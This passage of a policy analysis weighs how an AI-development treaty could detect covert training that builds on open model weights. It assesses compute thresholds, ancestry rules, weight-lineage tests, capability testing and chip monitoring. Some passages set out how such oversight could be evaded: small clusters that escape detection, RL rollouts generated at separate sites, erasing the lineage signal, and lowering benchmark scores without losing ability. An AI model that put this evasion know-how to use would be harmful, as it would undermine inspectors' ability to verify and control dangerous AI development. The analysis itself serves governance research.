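| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
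| 1,000 | Unclear | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably relatively easy | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

The cluster rule protects the ban on new large models much better than it protects the limit on post-training. Sixteen chips can't reach 10²⁴ FLOP in any useful time, but they could reach 10²³ in about ten weeks. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

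Real programs would take longer than the times in the table. RL uses perhaps 20% of the chips' 16-bit peak, which makes every time five times longer, so 16 H100s would need a year to reach 10²³ FLOP. Trinity Large's pretraining used only 11%. Memory also limits what 16 H100s can train. Together they hold about 1.3 terabytes, which is enough to store Trinity Large's weights but not to train the whole model in the ordinary way. A 27-billion-parameter model such as Qwen3.8 27B would fit easily. The 16-chip rule therefore restrains further training of the largest open models more than one would expect from the table, but it hardly restrains training of mid-sized ones.

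The four programs differ widely in how easily they could be detected. With 100 H100s at 20% utilisation, light fine-tuning of Trinity Large takes about a day, and RL on the scale of R1 takes about two months. Pretraining on the scale of Trinity Large takes two years, and further training on the scale of Composer 2 takes 16 years. A program needs thousands of chips to finish the two larger jobs in a few months. Arcee AI's cluster was equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, which falls between the sizes that Scher and colleagues rate as unclear and relatively easy to detect. Cursor would have needed roughly 13,000 H100s to do Composer 2's further training in 45 days, and intelligence services could probably find a cluster of that size.

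RL on the scale of R1 is the case most likely to escape detection. It could improve a model a great deal, and although it is close to or over the legal limit, it fits on a cluster small enough that inspectors may miss it. Only a program that starts from existing weights can gain so much from so few chips, because a model trained from scratch with the same 10²³ FLOP would be far weaker than V3.

These judgements about detection are untested estimates. They are least reliable for the governments under most suspicion, because a government hiding its own program would not help find the smaller sites. For such cases, Scher and colleagues propose intelligence gathering and surprise inspections.

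Inspectors would also have to recognise a forbidden run at a declared site, where they can see the chips but may not be able to see what the chips are doing. One method in the draft is to connect chips with slow links, which allow a finished model to answer users but make large training runs impractical. Slow links would also allow a site to generate attempts for RL, which is the same kind of work as answering users. For Composer 2, Fireworks generated these attempts at separate sites from Cursor's training. At a site like those, an inspector could rerun a sample of the work, find that it matched the operator's declaration, and still not know that another site was training on the results. The draft's definition of a cluster would cover both sites, since they work on the same task, but inspectors would have to discover the connection.

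Military and intelligence data centres are harder still to monitor. The draft allows sensitive sites to give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks, because states might otherwise refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues would still require evidence that these sites were not doing forbidden training. The treaty's technical body and the sites' owners would negotiate the details.

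## Rules that would cover models built on existing weights

Most compute rules would not cover a program that adds a few days of RL to a strong open model. Some proposals from lawyers and AI researchers would change what a rule counts, and others rely on tests of a model's abilities, limits on methods or limits on releasing weights.

### Counting a model's ancestors

The most direct way to cover models built on existing weights is an ancestry rule, which adds up the compute used to train a model, its base, and any earlier model the base came from. A strict version also includes the models that generated the training data.

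Suppose a covert program adds 10²³ FLOP of RL to a base that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is roughly what DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1. The new run alone only just reaches the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. Under an ancestry rule, the total is:

3 × 10²⁴ + 10²³ = 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is three times the draft's limit for new models, but only about a third of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. If the program also trained on answers from a teacher model that took 10²⁵ FLOP, the strict total would be 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold too.

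The new run makes up only 3% of the first total and less than 1% of the second, so the result depends almost entirely on the base and the teacher. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, any further training on this base would be illegal, even an afternoon of fine-tuning on a company's customer emails, so an ancestry rule with a limit this low would in effect ban modifying large open models.

Treaty drafters could avoid this by exempting small additions, such as those below 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft requires a report. The rule would still cover the covert run, which is ten times that size, but would exempt Arcee AI's light tuning of Trinity Large, which used 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

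Counting the compute of models that generated training data is harder to defend. Prime Intellect used at most 5 × 10²³ FLOP on INTELLECT-3, but its public datasets contained solutions from an updated DeepSeek-R1. A strict rule would add at least 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the teacher alone, even if Prime Intellect had used only a few of its answers. Text written by language models is also now common on the web, so almost any new model would inherit compute from many others, some of them undisclosed. A rule could exempt text that provably existed before a fixed date, such as 2021, but developers would have to document the age of trillions of tokens.

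Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute totals that developers reported themselves. None had a technical means of checking these totals, or of finding out whether a developer had avoided a threshold through fine-tuning or distillation. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in, tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Even then, a counter would record only the compute done on its own chip, not the compute that someone else had spent on the base model.

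### Counting further training above a share of the original

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes counting further training only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model. The proposed rule was meant for President Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

They wanted the smallest addition that reliably improves a model, and they took their data from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of how loss falls as training compute rises. The calculation has three steps:

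1. In the Chinchilla data, the standard deviation of the loss is about 1%. To be 95% sure that extra training has helped, one needs to see the loss fall by about 2%.
2. Loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15.
3. The compute needed for a 2% fall is therefore 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The European Commission's threshold of a third is about twice as high. The table applies both shares to further training of the base model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

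| Further training (FLOP) | Share of the base | Above 15%? | Above a third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 3% | No | No |
| 5 × 10²³ | 17% | Yes | No |
| 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 37% | Yes | Yes |

The covert run is too small for either rule. Pistillo and Villalobos would add up successive rounds of training, so five such runs on the same model would count. But a program with 100 H100s at 20% utilisation could train for almost nine months before passing the 15% threshold. Even then, the total would be about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a small fraction of the American threshold. The rule would matter to a program of this size only if a treaty combined it with a limit near 10²⁴ FLOP.

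The 15% figure also rests on the wrong kind of training for this purpose, because Chinchilla measured pretraining on general text, where a small addition of compute does little. By contrast, DeepSeek greatly improved V3's reasoning with RL that took about 3% as much compute as V3. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, citing a method that drastically improved a model's results on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

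They chose a high share because fine-tuning is common. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Most developers fine-tune with less than 1% of the pretraining compute, and some with less than 0.01%. No regulator could review all of that work, and most of it changes a model's style more than its abilities.

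Pistillo and Villalobos argue that a 15% rule would affect fewer than ten developers, because further training on that scale would cost more than $15 million, or 15% of the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. For a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 15% would cost only about $450,000, which many small companies could afford. A treaty with a low limit would therefore cover far more than ten developers, though still a tiny share of the people who fine-tune models.

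### Identifying the base

Both rules require an inspector to know which base a model came from. A lawful developer can declare the base. For a model found on a secret program's server, the inspector would have to work it out from the weights or from the model's answers.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare weights directly. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, each of which makes a correction to the data passing through it. Thakur and Khoury multiply together the weight matrices within a block to get one square matrix, M, with d rows. Training gives every model a similar pattern along the diagonal of this matrix, so that pattern reveals nothing about ancestry. They remove it:

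remainder = M − (sum of M's diagonal ÷ d) × the identity matrix

The remainder depends on the particular model. The lineage score is the average similarity between two models' remainders across all their blocks. It is 1 for identical models and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Thakur and Khoury tested the score on Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Its chat version scored 0.995, and Vicuna, a fine-tuned model from another group, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta made with extensive continued pretraining on code, scored 0.336. Seven models with the same architecture that other developers trained independently scored at most 0.0004. Reordering a model's internal units, which does not affect what it computes, left the score unchanged.

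The results are clear for lightly fine-tuned models, and in CodeLlama the signal survived much heavier training. But Cursor's training of Composer 2 took several times as much compute as training its base model, and nobody has published a score for a case like that. Thakur and Khoury also tried to erase the signal from very small models. Lowering the score to the detection threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. They warn that other attacks might work better.

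Several conditions limit the method's use in an inspection:

- The inspector needs the weights of both models. For an open base this is easy. For a stolen one, the victim would have to lend its own weights or run the comparison itself.
- Both models must have the same number of layers and the same width.
- The threshold comes from unrelated models with the same architecture. With seven of them, the formal guarantee is only that an unrelated model has at most a one-in-eight chance of a false match, although the actual gap in scores was enormous. For a trillion-parameter design such as Kimi K2.5, there may be no independently trained models to compare.
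- A model trained from random weights on a teacher's answers counts as unrelated to the teacher. In a test on small models, such students scored 0.002, no higher than strangers. An inspector could not use this method to enforce the part of an ancestry rule that covers training data.

The score does not show which of two models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes inferring the order from changes in how well models predict text. For an open base, the release date usually establishes the order, so the inference would be more useful for several unpublished models from one program.

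Other methods need only a model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so its test sends many varied prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, then checks whether the two agree more often than unrelated models do. *Stemma* (2026) converts answers into a limited set of choices so that differences in wording matter less, and reports separating related from unrelated models better than earlier methods across several kinds of adaptation.

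These tests can identify a model's family more easily than its parent. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words that models consider most likely in response to 250 fixed knowledge questions. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it narrowed the search to a few close relatives but had difficulty identifying the exact parent. That may be enough to show that a program used someone else's weights, but an ancestry total depends on which relative is the parent. For example, Kimi K2 took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, while its direct descendant, K2.5, took twice that in total.

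A match in a lineage test shows where a model came from, and a difference from the published file shows that someone has changed it, but neither shows how much compute the change took. Lineage tests are therefore better suited to enforcing a rule against any substantial modification of certain models than to enforcing a 15% rule. To enforce either rule, an inspector must first obtain the suspected model's weights, or at least its outputs, and a secret program would not provide them.

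### Adjusting for reuse and distillation

A student model can gain much of a teacher's ability with less compute than the teacher needed. Besides distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos consider two ways to do this. In kickstarting, a trained agent guides a new one, which may eventually surpass its teacher. Reincarnation reuses earlier agents to speed up reinforcement learning.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that methods such as kickstarting, reincarnation and distillation reduce training compute by up to tenfold. In one experiment, kickstarted agents matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation saved 10 to 15 times the compute when the new agent only had to match the earlier one, but 2 to 5 times when it had to beat it. In the distillation data they plot, the best students needed 60% less compute than ordinary models of the same performance, a 2.5-fold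 saving. They note that most of the experiments behind their figures were not designed to measure such savings.

They suggest that a student should fall under the rules whenever its teacher was above the threshold, which would stop a developer from training a large teacher in private and selling only its smaller student. They also suggest lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States and 10²⁴ in the EU, for any model that reuses another in these ways.

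The lower EU threshold would cover the covert program if regulators counted the compute used to train its base model, but not if they counted only the 10²³ FLOP of new training. The threshold might also cover Trinity Large, which Arcee AI pretrained from scratch with 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because language models had rewritten much of its training text. Such a rule would create disputes over, for example, whether rewriting web pages counts as distillation.

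At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with a model above 10²⁴ FLOP and concluded that regulators could manage that number. Their conclusion becomes less convincing each year as the number of models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover many more. The problem is worse for ordinary regulation than for a treaty that stopped large training runs, because the treaty would slow this growth.

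Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains the larger one. Published savings range from 20% to 76%. Expansion might make a program less limited by the size of the model it downloads, but most of the experiments they cite used small, old designs such as BERT and GPT-2, so the results are weak evidence about models with a trillion parameters.

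### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length improve when they can use more compute to work on a problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in this compute is worth about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pretraining compute. By this rule, a model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one pretrained with nearly 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more compute on each problem.

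His possible fix has two rules. The first would cover every model pretrained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the second would cover models above a smaller figure, such as 10²⁴, if their post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. The covert program and DeepSeek-R1 are both far below 10²⁶ FLOP, but the second rule would cover them. The covert program's base model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and RL of this kind teaches a model to reason.

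Ord himself doubts the idea, because it is more complex than a single number and has fewer clear boundaries. For example, an inspector would have to decide how much RL makes a model a reasoning model. Many methods also stop helping after a certain amount of extra computation, so the conversion to pretraining compute holds only up to that amount.

The distinction also matters much less than it did when Ord proposed it. Developers now routinely train models to reason before releasing them, so the second part would cover most strong open models at release and in practice be close to a plain threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would identify good starting points for a secret program but add nothing when the program trained one of them further.

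Ord considers also counting the computation used to generate answers, which Pistillo and Villalobos recommend in some cases. He points out that the rule would then depend on how someone used a model, so the same weights could be lawful for one user and restricted for another.

### Whether compute is worth counting

All these repairs still use compute as the measure. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) considers that measure shortsighted and likely to fail. The link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at a given scale. Small models often outperform much larger ones, as when Aya 23 8B easily beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Hooker attributes much of the recent progress to better data and methods.

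Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but none of these links is perfect. They defend the threshold as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, which then determines what the developer has to do. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, whatever their content.

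The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hooker compares old large models with newer small ones, which shows that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, but not that a developer can cut compute at a given moment without losing ability. Heim and Koessler say a developer can't, and they are probably right for models trained from scratch with the same methods.

That defence fails for models built on existing weights, because a program can benefit from compute that someone else used. A filter that counts only new training then fails in the way Hooker describes, and one that also counts the compute used to train the original weights selects almost every model.

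Hooker recommends an index built from several measures and a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of new models. A moving threshold would suit a market in which models keep growing. But under a treaty that stopped large training runs, new models would be small, and a threshold based on the top few percent of them could fall until it covered modest research projects.

Low thresholds burden ordinary users. More than 200 models had passed 10²³ FLOP by the time *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* was published, up from two in 2017. That article considered lower thresholds unwarranted because models of that size had not yet posed extreme risks and each additional model covered would burden developers and regulators. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) counters that merely registering a model is a small burden and helps a government understand the field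 much better.

A treaty's effect on ordinary users would depend more on what it counts than on where it sets the threshold. The MIRI draft's reporting threshold is about a thousand times the compute used for s1 and fifty times that of the university RL runs on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so students and hobbyists would rarely reach it. An ancestry rule with no minimum would cover any of them who fine-tuned a large open model.

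### Testing abilities

Testing a model's capabilities avoids the question of which weights it was built on, because the score reflects the base and the later training together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that capability thresholds are more directly linked to hazards than compute is.

A secret program, however, would not submit its model for testing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects tests as the main threshold because they can't cover every risk from an advanced system. Heim and Koessler add that a developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risks are unacceptable.

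Testing is more useful on the base model, before anyone builds on it. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators fine-tune a model before testing it, so that the result reflects what it could become. This would give a treaty body some warning about which open models are the best starting points, but the quality of the warning would depend on the evaluators' effort. An evaluator who fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 for a week would not have seen the coding ability that Cursor reached with around 10²⁵ FLOP.

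### Restricting methods and research

A rule can also restrict methods, as the MIRI draft does by limiting the code of declared runs to techniques on an approved list. If the list excluded RL for general reasoning, inspectors who found such a run could stop it without estimating its FLOP. This rule would apply to the covert run more reliably than a limit of 10²³ FLOP, because a FLOP estimate depends on assumptions about utilisation and on which operations count.

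However, a ban would seriously harm lawful companies, which use the same methods for ordinary products. It also could not withdraw what developers have already published. DeepSeek, Ai2, Prime Intellect and Cursor have all described how they ran RL on large models, and a secret program could follow those reports.

Restrictions on research target methods that nobody has found yet. Barnett argues that governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months, because better methods keep lowering the compute a dangerous model requires. He would restrict research that raises general ability and work on distributed training, which spreads one training run over many small clusters. He considers past algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so delaying restrictions would do lasting harm.

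States would find these restrictions hard to verify. Researchers could avoid the interviews that the MIRI draft proposes by moving to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government may also keep foreigners out of its classified laboratories even when no forbidden work goes on there, so other governments could not tell from a refusal whether it was breaking the rules. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Inspectors under those treaties could count missiles, but a better training method may leave no physical evidence beyond a few pages of notes.

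### Controlling release and use

The rules above leave strong base models in circulation. Before any treaty exists, governments could instead stop developers from releasing the weights of very capable models. Barnett warns that if a regime permits the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, restraint may no longer be possible. He recommends that developers report their models' abilities to governments, so that officials know of a dangerous model before its release.

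A limit on releasing weights would restrict the models that future programs could build on, though withheld weights could still be stolen. It would not affect models that are already public, since no state can prove that it has deleted its copies. It would also need China's agreement, because Chinese companies release most of the strongest open weights. Companies such as Cursor and Prime Intellect would lose the starting points for their products.

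Ord suggests that losing control over weights may matter less in future if more of a model's ability comes from computation at the time of use, because whoever downloads or steals the weights would still have to pay for that computation. This would hold back a small group more than a state with thousands of chips. Ord was considering a future in which pretraining stalled near the scale of GPT-4, but developers have since trained much larger base models.

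If a dangerous model gets out, Barnett describes two ways to monitor the chips that run it. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as weapons design or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. They could check the models with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if even one weight does. Thakur and Khoury list that sensitivity as a weakness for tracing a model's ancestry, because any fine-tuning breaks the match, but it helps at a declared site, where an inspector would see at once that someone had altered an approved model.

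The check works only where inspectors can reach the chips, and models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run on clusters too small to be monitored under the MIRI draft. Barnett warns that extending monitoring to such clusters might be prohibitively difficult.
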